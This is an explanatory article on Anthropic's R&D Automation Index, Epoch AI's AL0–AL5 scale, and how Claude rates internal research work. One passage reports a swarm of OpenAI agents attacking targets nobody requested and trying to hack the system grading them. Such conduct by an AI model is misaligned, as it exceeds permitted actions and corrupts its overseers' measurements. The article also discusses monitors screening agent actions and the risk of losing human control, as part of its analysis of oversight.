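# The Anthropic R&amp;D Automation Index and its automation levels, AL0 to AL5

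## What the index is and why Anthropic published it

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index measures how much of Anthropic's AI research and development (AI R&D) is now done by the company's own model, Claude. AI R&D is the research and engineering that goes into building and improving AI models. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, is one of the few "frontier" labs, which train the most capable AI systems. It first published the index on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that also gave figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic sorts AI R&D into categories and gives each one an automation level, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

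For August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI R&D at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. None of the work reached AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where Claude "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close human direction. Claude had led under 1% of the work in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a detailed summary from a Chinese technology news site. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report, gives the starting figure as 1% in March. By either account, the share rose by about 25 percentage points within about half a year.

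### What building a model involves

A lab trains a large language model in two stages. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the lab rewards it for doing well at set tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

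The training itself is computation, and people do the work around it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides that work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and monitor the training runs. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which ideas to try next. Both kinds of work vary with seniority. A new employee might be asked to fix a broken button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

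Until about 2023, people at Anthropic did all this on their laptops, much as they would at any other technology company. Then chatbots began to supply snippets of code, which engineers copied into a text editor. Since 2025 staff have increasingly used agents, AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. An agent can edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and it can pass parts of the job to other agents. Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little instruction. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days.

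If agents took over all engineering and research, including the choice of what to work on, a model could design and train its own successor without human help, and the successor could do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic has not reached it and that it is not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Their main worry is that people could lose control. Today's models occasionally misbehave, and these faults might become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next, until people could no longer correct them. Favaro and Clark also say the models might be aligned enough with human intentions, and good enough at research, to solve safety problems that people have not.

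The term "recursive self-improvement" also has a looser use, which can confuse readers of Anthropic's documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen", meaning that AI was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI. Favaro and Clark use the term only for the fully autonomous case. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which is equivalent to their stricter sense. Nothing in the index was at AL5 in August, so it gives no sign that Anthropic had reached that point, though it does show a good deal of what Amodei described in September.

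### Why outsiders see so little of this

Customers can't tell from an AI model's name, price or published test scores who wrote its training code or chose the experiments behind it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI R&D as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies have a commercial reason to share little, because a detailed account of how a lab works could help its rivals.

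That reason still applies when a lab gives outsiders access. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, obtained a high level of access to study how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with its highest-level conclusions about risk intact, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers shared METR's uncertainty about it.

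Public test scores look like a substitute for the index. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, gives a model a real codebase and bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to the top of the range in two years. METR's best-known measure estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. That estimate rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

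These results show what a model can do when given a task, but not whether a lab actually hands over such tasks or how closely people direct the work. Two labs could release models with identical scores even if people had built one almost by hand and agents had done most of the work on the other. Favaro and Clark accept this limit and conclude that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability tests may not reflect automation in real workplaces. They added that such tests are weak at showing whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, and whether human oversight can keep pace. They proposed a set of metrics to track to address these gaps. Anthropic's three September measurements correspond closely to those concerns.

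### From the June essay to the September post

*When AI builds itself* was a first attempt to supply evidence from inside an AI company. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. They also described a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model, in which Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

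A third piece of evidence came from a research project in which Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

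Each of these findings covers only one part of the work. The code figure leaves out the choice of experiments, the speed test is a fixed exercise, and the safety project is a single case with a goal that people had set. Nobody can calculate Claude's share of Anthropic's AI R&D as a whole from these findings, and the index was an attempt to measure it.

Favaro and Clark ended the essay by saying they thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification was the hard part, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A lab that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

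By September, Amodei had moved from discussing the option of a slowdown to calling for one. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which Puel (2026) presented to French readers on 12 September in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments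 would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

The index followed five days later. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, treated it as supplying a missing part of Amodei's plan. This seems right, because labs can hardly agree on a limit to AI-led development without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic's stated purpose was to inform the public. It wrote that while the world considers a slowdown, labs should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", so that society can decide what to do with the information.

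Anthropic benefits from a high and fast-rising figure, which supports its chief executive's argument for pacing and advertises Claude. This doesn't show that the figure is wrong, but Anthropic chose the method, took the measurements and published the result. It calls the measurements prototypes, and according to IT之家 it acknowledges that comparing labs would need a common method and independent verification. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work.

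### The two companion measurements

The second measurement in the post concerns the oversight of agents. Soni reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or somewhat over 21,000 actions. Another system checks work the agents have already finished and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but only about 50 of the most serious reach a human reviewer. The low blocking rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the agents seldom attempted dangerous actions or that the monitor missed many of them.

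The third measurement is how Anthropic divides its computing power, or compute. Anthropic included it partly because compute is one of the easier inputs to AI R&D for outsiders to verify, which would make it useful in any agreement on pacing. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research. The share was about 12% within the research that AI carried out. Anthropic regards these figures as conservative because it counted work that advances both safety and capability as capability work, and left out a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need much less compute than training a frontier model, so it could take up a considerably larger share of staff effort than 6%. A single week is also a small sample, and a week with a large training run would presumably show a lower share than one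 without.

Anthropic said it would expect all three measurements to shift if labs coordinated on pacing the frontier. The compute split is the most likely to change, since Amodei wants labs to spend the time they gain on making models safe. The share of work that Claude leads could also change if an agreement limited how much of its development work a lab may hand to AI. The August figures describe a company working without such an agreement. If one came into force, a fall in the 26% might reflect the new rules rather than a decline in Claude's capabilities.

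## The six levels and the lines between them

The 26% figure covers the work that Anthropic rated at AL4, so it depends on what separates AL4 from AL3. The definitions come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published on 17 June 2026. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks, which economists use to track automation. Denain, Kwon and Ho found its entries far too vague to describe research at a frontier lab, so they drafted their own task list. They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI systems automate it. They also hoped to give researchers a common vocabulary, and Anthropic adopted the rating scale three months later.

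The table shows Epoch AI's wording beside Anthropic's version. The right-hand column is a translation of two Chinese summaries of Anthropic's post, one by IT之家 and the other by 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai.

| Level | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AL0) | "Not used, AI adds nothing" | No AI involvement |
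| 1 (AL1) | "Marginal, occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming, or polishing writeups", with no change to how people work or who does the job | AI assists (IT之家 gives one label for AL1 and AL2) |
| 2 (AL2) | "Assists, with meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task"; the human "mostly drives and reviews everything" | AI assists |
| 3 (AL3) | "Collaborates, with AI doing large chunks under close human direction"; the human "still makes calls and stitches things together" | AI collaborates |
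| 4 (AL4) | "Leads", with AI "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask"; the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" | AI leads: it does most of the work end to end from a high-level goal, while people supervise, check and make the final decision |
| 5 (AL5) | "Autonomous, end to end with little or no human involvement" | Fully autonomous, with no need for human intervention |

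Epoch AI labels the levels with numbers only. The prefix "AL" seems to be Anthropic's addition, although IT之家 credits the AL0 to AL5 system to Epoch AI.

The two versions differ most at the top. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no" human involvement, while IT之家 describes AL5 as needing no human intervention. If an agent repaired faulty software every night and an engineer skimmed a summary once a month, the work would be a 5 on Epoch AI's scale but would fall just short of AL5 as IT之家 describes it. Anthropic found no work at AL5 in August, but this finding means less if a monthly glance is enough to disqualify a task. The stricter wording may be a journalist's shorthand, since Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's scale.

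The sources differ less on AL4. Epoch AI says the human "course-corrects", which implies stepping in during the work. 吕 says people supervise, check and make the final decision, while IT之家 mentions only supervision. An engineer who redirects Claude twice during a job easily fits Epoch AI's description of AL4, but is doing more than IT之家's summary describes.

### Four things in one number

A level combines how much of the work AI does, who directs it, who makes the decisions along the way, and who checks the result. These don't have to change together, so one number may not be enough to describe them.

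Epoch AI's definitions don't cover all four at every level. The definition of level 2 covers the amount of work, the direction ("mostly drives") and the checking ("reviews everything"). At level 3 the human directs, decides and joins the pieces together, but the definition doesn't mention checking. The definition of level 4 includes checking again, as supervision and approval, and the AI presumably makes the smaller decisions during the task. At level 5 the only criterion besides doing the work end to end is how little people are involved. Choosing between levels 2 and 3 therefore involves different criteria from choosing between levels 4 and 5.

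Some ways of working fit the scale badly. If Claude picks the next experiment and a researcher codes and runs it by hand, the AI has made the most important decision but done almost none of the work. A rater who looked at the amount of work would probably choose AL1 or AL2. The level also doesn't record how thoroughly people check the AI's work. If Claude works alone for a week on a program, that could be AL4 whether two engineers then spend a week checking it line by line or review it in ten minutes. That difference matters to anyone worried about people losing control of AI development.

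At AL4, Claude "leads" a task, but a human still supplies the request. Claude can lead the repair of a program, for example, without having any say in why the program exists. Wheatley describes the move from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take AI research. An AL4 rating implies this only where the task itself is to choose a direction, and 吕 writes that deciding what to do still depends on people.

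A single level also leaves out variation within one kind of work. 吕 reports that OpenAI's automated "research intern", a milestone the company announced in early September, needs frequent human intervention once a task takes more than four hours. On that pattern, AI would lead short tasks and only collaborate on long ones, even within the same category.

The level numbers are ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily the same size as the step from 3 to 4, so an average level would have no clear meaning. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting the share of work at or above a given level. But a category of work could rise from AL0 to AL3, a major change for the people doing it, without changing the headline figure. The metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed would let a lab track human oversight separately from the amount of automation.

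### One broken pipeline at every level

Anthropic's example of AL4, as 吕 reports it, is a data pipeline that fails overnight. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, cleans it and passes it on, for example to a training run. The other five examples in the list below are invented and follow Epoch AI's definitions.

- AL0 (invented): An engineer reads the logs in the morning and finds that one source of data has changed the way it writes dates. She rewrites the code that reads them, tests it and restarts the pipeline. She uses no AI.
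- AL1 (invented): She does all the same work, but asks Claude what an unfamiliar error message means and has it polish her note to colleagues. The repair takes about as long as before.
- AL2 (invented): She pastes the log into Claude, which points to the dates and later drafts a few lines of code. This saves her an hour. She decides where to look, reviews every line and does the rest herself.
- AL3 (invented): She tells Claude to search the logs, and it comes back with three possible causes. She picks one. Claude writes the whole fix, and she tells it which cases to test, fits the new code into the existing program and reruns the pipeline.
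- AL4 (Anthropic's example): The engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes a fix, tests it and deals with new problems as they come up. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The engineer checks the work and decides whether to deploy the fix.
- AL5 (invented): The failure automatically starts a Claude agent, which repairs the pipeline, deploys the fix and files a note. The engineer hears about it only if she looks.

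Claude writes nearly all the code at AL3, AL4 and AL5. AL3 and AL4 differ in how many decisions the engineer makes during the repair. The repair itself may be the same at AL4 and AL5. To move this task from AL4 to AL5, the company only has to set failures to trigger the agent and let the agent deploy its own fixes, which it could do without a better model.

The pipeline is also a favourable case for AI because the result is easy to check. A repaired pipeline either runs or doesn't, and Claude can compare the new output with the old. Much research is less clear-cut. Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success or failure. Nobody can check the choice of a research direction with the kind of comparison that lets an engineer approve a pipeline repair.

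### Hard cases

According to 吕, Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is subjective. The headline figure depends heavily on where raters draw that boundary, because at least 64% of the work was at AL3, just below it. If a more generous rater moved a quarter of that work up to AL4, the AI-led share would rise from 26% to about 42% without any change in how people at Anthropic work.

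If Claude does 90% of the work on a task and a human supplies the key idea, the task is AL4 by amount of work, since Claude has done "most of the task", but it looks more like AL3 when judged by who made the decision that mattered. The timing of the idea can help settle which level applies. If the engineer in the pipeline example says at the start, "Fix this, and I think it's the dates", her idea is part of the request, and Claude may still lead. If Claude is stuck for an hour until she suggests the dates, a rater could treat her remark as a course correction, which AL4 allows, or as one of the "calls" that people make at AL3. Epoch AI's wording fits either reading. It also doesn't specify what the 90% measures, which could be hours, lines of code or steps completed.

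A lab can avoid this problem by dividing its work into finer tasks. If "having the idea" and "carrying it out" are listed as separate tasks, the first might get a 1 and the second a 4. With a coarser list, the human's idea and Claude's work would share one rating, and the rater would have to decide which counts for more. Epoch AI tried to split tasks wherever AI might automate the parts at very different times, and took particular care over tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method.

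Work is also hard to classify when AI does everything and a human approves the result without reading it. It formally counts as AL4, because a person approved the output, but it is very close to Epoch AI's 5, because that person did little more than click. A rater working from records may be unable to tell a careful approval from a careless one, because both leave the same log entry.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing and by monitoring chains of agents. This doesn't prove that people approve work unread, but they are unlikely to read all of it. Some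 of the work now at AL4 may therefore involve very little human judgement, and the finding that nothing had reached AL5 partly depends on how the rater treats nominal approval.

When one person supervises fifty agents, an eight-hour day allows less than ten minutes of attention for each. If the supervisor sets each task, checks in occasionally and approves the results, every task could be AL4, just as it could with a single agent. This is because the level describes the kind of role a person has, even though each agent now gets 98% less attention. A rater could reasonably place some of these tasks at AL5, but Epoch AI doesn't specify the minimum supervision AL4 requires.

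Fifty agents may also direct one another. Wheatley notes that agents delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents, and 吕 reports that Anthropic's agents assign each other work and correct each other's mistakes through a shared messaging system. A sub-agent may work under very close direction from another agent, but that wouldn't make the work AL3, because Epoch AI's AL3 requires close *human* direction. It seems most sensible to rate the whole job the human handed over, from the original request to the final approval. Rating each sub-agent's piece separately could make the work look fully autonomous because the human dealt only with the agent in charge.

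### What AI could do and what it does

Epoch AI and Anthropic apply the same levels to different things. Denain, Kwon and Ho gave their own opinion of how much "current AIs automate" each task, an exercise they called "quite subjective", and didn't examine any particular lab's work. They also move between AI's ability and its use. They hoped the ratings would indicate what AI "can and can't automate", and suggested internal benchmarks as a better way to produce them. But they also suggested that a lab could sort its records of AI use by task, which would show what staff hand over to AI.

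Anthropic's ratings describe how work is done in practice, and the company presents the index as a measure of "the extent to which AI is building the next version of itself". IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew its categories from internal work records and had Claude investigate how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a guide on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, points out that measuring how work is done lets outsiders relate the inputs to a model, such as computing power, to the model's abilities.

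An AL rating in the index can therefore be lower than Claude's ability would allow. Engineers may not trust the model with a task, may not have tried it yet, or may work under a rule that a person must approve every change. If such a rule covered a whole category, that category could not reach the stricter version of AL5 however capable the model became. Anthropic wasn't running any of the measured work without people in August, so none of it was rated AL5, but Claude might have been able to do some of it alone.

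The rating can also be higher than Claude's ability justifies. None of the definitions requires AI to do the work as well as a person would. A hurried team might give Claude whole tasks that it does only moderately well and accept the results, and those tasks could still count as AL4. A rise in the index could therefore come from better models, greater trust in the same models, or lower standards for the finished work. Epoch AI's June ratings and Anthropic's August ratings also can't be combined into a trend, because the June ratings reflect three researchers' view of AI systems in general, while the August ratings describe what one company did with its own model.

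### Comparison with other scales

IT之家 compares the automation levels to those used for self-driving cars, which also run from 0 to 5 and are defined in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. J3016 grades a driving system by which parts of the driving it performs, whether a human must watch the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works everywhere or only in certain conditions. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly. At Level 3, it drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At Level 4, it needs no human to watch or take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as a particular city. At Level 5, it has no such limits.

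AL4 involves more human oversight than Level 4 driving automation, despite the shared number. A Level 4 car can carry a sleeping passenger, but at AL4 a human supervises Claude and approves what it produces. In that respect AL4 is closer to Level 2, where the car does most of the driving and a person remains responsible for watching it. However, a Level 2 driver has to react within seconds, while an engineer can often check Claude's work after it is finished.

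J3016 also keeps the conditions separate from the level. A car maker can claim Level 4 for dry city streets without claiming anything about snow. Epoch AI's scale doesn't separate them, so the rating for pipeline repairs would cover both routine failures and strange ones that happen once a year. An SAE level also describes a system's design. A car's system is still Level 2 if the owner never switches it on, whereas a category of work would be rated AL0 if Claude were not used for it.

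Software developers have their own scale, a ladder of AI use that the engineer Steve Yegge published in *Welcome to Gas Town*. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls it the one people mention most often. It grades developers by how far they have adopted AI and how much they trust a single agent to work alone. Osmani considers it a fairly good measure of risk in early 2026, but argues that one rung can't capture the skill of running many agents at once. Osmani would keep that skill separate from the question of how far to let a single agent go.

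Osmani also argues that engineers should choose the level of autonomy for each task. Low autonomy limits the risk and makes mistakes easier to undo, while higher autonomy suits well-defined jobs, such as having many agents restructure a large codebase safely. Engineers should ask "what level does this task deserve, and what verification makes that level defensible?" Anthropic's index records the level at which the work took place. To judge whether that level was defensible, an outsider would also need to know how Anthropic checked the work, which can differ widely between two tasks at AL4.

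## Which work is counted

Before Anthropic could calculate that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D, it needed a list of everything that AI R&D includes. Automation levels apply to particular tasks, so calculating the share of tasks at AL4 requires a full list of tasks. Economists who study automation also analyze work by task. One of their basic points, which Owen (2024) summarizes in *Automation of AI R&D*, is that machines take over tasks rather than occupations, so some parts of a job can change completely while the rest stays the same. For example, an AI researcher might hand all debugging to an agent and still choose every experiment.

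The percentage also depends on how the list divides the work. Suppose a researcher's job has two entries, writing code at AL4 and choosing experiments at AL1. If both count equally, AI leads 50% of the job. If the list splits "writing code" into drafting, testing, debugging and documenting, AI leads four of the five entries, or 80%, though the job hasn't changed. Weighting the entries, for instance by hours, reduces this problem, but somebody still has to decide what goes on the list.

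Epoch AI wanted a task list partly to help forecasters, who tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as the computing power that goes into AI. To predict from that trend when research will be automated, they have to guess how much computing power a model needs to match the best human researchers. With a task list, they could see which parts of the job a rising test score does and doesn't cover, and track the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over.

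### Why O\*NET is too coarse

Economists use the US government's O\*NET database to estimate how many American workers could be heavily affected by language models, or how much AI might add to economic growth. The database's closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". As Epoch AI points out, almost everything an AI engineer does involves software, and O\*NET offers nothing more detailed. A rater would have to assign the same automation level to inventing a new training method and correcting a misspelt file name.

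O\*NET's vagueness is understandable, since its designers set out to map the entire US economy before large language models existed. The vagueness probably matters less to an economist comparing hundreds of occupations than to someone studying one closely. But even across the whole economy, attempts to predict automation from the features of tasks have a mixed record. Owen estimates that they explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages during earlier waves of automation. These methods also can't predict anything as specific as when AI could take over half the researcher-hours that go into a frontier model.

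### Epoch AI's list

Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore made a list of tasks for AI R&D alone, drawing on a literature review and their own brainstorming. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the phases of a project: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Each category has inputs and outputs. For "run", the inputs might be a finished benchmark and the infrastructure to support it, and the output might be a set of results.

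Epoch AI divides "run" into three subcategories. "Monitoring runs" means watching training and testing, catching problems as they appear, and recovering the run. "Hardware infrastructure operations" means keeping large computing clusters working and in use. "Inference reliability engineering" means keeping the models that customers use stable and fast. Each subcategory contains individual tasks.

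The authors split tasks whose parts AI might automate at different times. In monitoring a training run, for example, software can easily notice that a model's error rate has jumped, but deciding whether to go back to yesterday's saved copy and discard a day of expensive computation takes more judgement. A single rating for both parts would probably fall somewhere in between and be accurate for neither. The authors divided "taste" tasks more finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

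In 2024, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, whose answers show how much the prospects for automation can vary within one phase of research. The table gives Owen's summary of what they thought would be easier or harder for AI to automate.

| Part of the work | Examples | Outlook in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction, thinking of ways to improve a system | Harder |
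| Detailed planning | Planning experiments, setting priorities | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing code, creating a dataset | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Reducing the use of computing power or memory | Unclear |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause and fixing it | Easier |
| Organising training across many machines | Allocating computing power, investigating network faults | Unclear |
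| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, resolving errors | Easier |
| Analysing results | Judging whether results confirm a hypothesis | Harder |

Monitoring and organising a run are both part of running experiments, but the researchers were more confident that monitoring could be automated. They thought it was often repetitive and time-consuming, though an AI might need to be very reliable to do it. Much of the knowledge needed to organise a large run isn't in the text that models learn from, and the researchers weren't sure how serious an obstacle that was. Agents have taken on much of this work since the researchers made these predictions in 2024, but the predictions help explain why a list needs more than six entries.

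Owen's six areas of work are also close to Epoch AI's six categories. Owen's were creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating and studying other people's work. Denain, Kwon and Ho say earlier work inspired their categories. Owen's report, which Epoch AI also published, is a likely influence, and Owen later gave them feedback on their list.

They considered arranging the tasks by stage of model development instead (pretraining, later training and running the finished model), but decided against it because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under several stages and others wouldn't fit under any.

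### The authors' caveats

Epoch AI published the list in Gradient Updates, a newsletter for more opinionated or informal pieces, with a notice that posts represent only their authors' views. Denain, Kwon and Ho call the list a first attempt. They expect that they have missed some tasks and described others wrongly, and they want later versions to have fewer overlaps and gaps. They say that even a perfect list would not be enough, because someone would also have to measure how well AI does each task.

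Their other caveats apply to any such list, including Anthropic's. One concerns the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress that many experts expect once AI can fully automate AI research. Nobody knows which tasks AI has to take over before the explosion begins, so a forecaster can't use the list as a warning of it. Epoch AI notes that an explosion could start well before AI has automated everything, because partial automation already speeds up the work.

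Tasks can also disappear without AI learning to do them. Human researchers write memos to share their findings with colleagues, but AI systems may have other ways of communicating with each other. If they do, a low rating for memo-writing would suggest an obstacle that doesn't exist. A more serious problem is that future AI systems might make progress by methods very different from today's research. The authors write that a list based on how humans work "would completely miss the action" in that case.

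### How Anthropic built its own list

For each week of July 2026, Anthropic randomly sampled 20% of the people in the departments that build its models. A Claude agent then used internal documents and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, to reconstruct each person's week as a series of tasks.

This produced about 15,000 tasks. According to IT之家, Anthropic grouped them into 542 categories, or "nodes", of which 378 are at the finest level of detail and the other 164 are broader headings. Each of the finest categories covers about 40 of the original tasks on average.

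For example, an engineer might write on Slack on Monday that a model's test scores have dropped overnight, share a document on Tuesday showing that a faulty test caused the drop, and comment on Thursday on a colleague's plan for a new dataset. The agent would record at least two tasks from these traces: finding the cause of the drop and reviewing the plan. The first might go into a narrow category, such as "diagnosing changes in test scores", with similar tasks from other people's weeks. That category would belong to a broader one for testing models.

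Anthropic then froze the list so that later changes in the share led would reflect changes in how the work is done, not in which work is counted.

A random draw avoids the bias of asking for volunteers, who might be Anthropic's keenest users of AI. The agent works from records made at the time, so the result doesn't depend on people's memory of their week. Because the records cover what employees did with or without AI, the list can include work that Claude had no part in. A list drawn only from logs of AI use would leave that work out and make AI's share look larger than it is.

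### What Anthropic took from Epoch AI

Anthropic borrowed Epoch AI's levels, but the categories appear to be its own. IT之家 reports that they came from sorting the 15,000 tasks. Anthropic's list is also longer, with about six times as many entries at its finest level. Both lists must include some of the same work, such as monitoring training runs, which any lab that trains models has to do. But nothing indicates that Anthropic used Epoch AI's six phases or its sixty-odd tasks as a template. OpenAI did use Epoch AI's taxonomy.

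The two lists are also likely to have different gaps. Denain, Kwon and Ho could include a task such as choosing a research direction because they knew it mattered, even if it seldom produces a document. But as outsiders they could easily overlook routine chores that take up much of a lab's week. Anthropic's method should pick up those chores, but it depends on people leaving some record of their work.

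### What the procedure can miss

A decision that two researchers reach over lunch may leave no record, or only a one-line message announcing the result. Reading and thinking also leave few traces. High-level planning is especially easy to miss. Owen's interviewees considered it the hardest work to automate, and said it takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity. AI agents, by contrast, tend to leave detailed logs. A list made from written records therefore probably overrepresents AI's work and underrepresents human judgement, which would raise the measured share of work that AI leads.

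Anthropic, or the outside evaluators embedded there, could check how much this matters by interviewing some of the sampled employees and comparing their accounts with the agent's. The interviews would also catch mistakes the agent made in turning scattered messages into tasks.

Sampling people creates a gap in the opposite direction. If one agent starts another overnight and the second repairs a dataset, that repair enters the list only if it appears in the records of a sampled employee's week. There could be a lot of such work, because the six agent hours per employee hour that Wilmers and colleagues reported cover only "interactive" agents. They also describe agents taking part in Slack conversations, so the agent that reconstructs a week has to separate what a person did from what that person's agents did.

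This matters most for AL5. If agents had entirely taken over some kind of work before July, no employee would have been doing it, and the sample might have missed it. The finding that none of the work was fully autonomous could therefore partly reflect how Anthropic made the list. The gap is smaller for work that both people and agents do, because once a category is on the list, its rating can include work that agents do without people, even if the original sample missed that work.

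The index also leaves out departments that don't build models. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread through the company. Those changes don't affect the 26%. This is reasonable for a measure of AI R&D, but it means the figure doesn't describe how far AI has automated the company as a whole. Departments also don't mark the boundary of model-building work exactly. A lawyer who secures the right to train on a collection of books contributes to the next model, as does an outside firm that writes practice problems for it, but neither works in a model-building department. Owen drew a similar line and left out chip design, which can greatly affect AI progress but isn't directly part of AI researchers' work.

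The list covers a single month, so work that comes up once or twice a year, such as planning a new computing cluster, could be missing because nobody did it in July. If Anthropic drew a new 20% of employees each week, an employee had about a 59% chance of being in the sample at least once in four weeks. Common work was almost certain to appear, because many people do it. A task that ten people did in one week had an 89% chance of reaching the sample, compared with 20% for a task that one person did.

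A list frozen in July also leaves out kinds of work that began later. Keeping track of agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", may be one example, though some of it was probably under way in July and the list may have a category for it. If agents take over more of the older tasks and people move to new ones that aren't on the list, the share led will rise partly because the index no longer covers much of what people do.

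## How Claude rates the work, and how far the ratings can be trusted

After Anthropic settled on its list of 378 narrow categories, it had Claude assign each one a level, because rating them by hand for every update would take a lot of researchers' time. The 26% is therefore Claude's estimate of how much of the work Claude leads.

### An investigator and a judge

According to IT之家, Claude rates the work in two stages. A Claude agent first investigates how staff did the tasks in a category and how much AI took part. A separate copy of Claude, the judge model, then reads the evidence and assigns a level from AL0 to AL5. The agent presumably works from the same kinds of internal documents and Slack messages that were used to compile the list.

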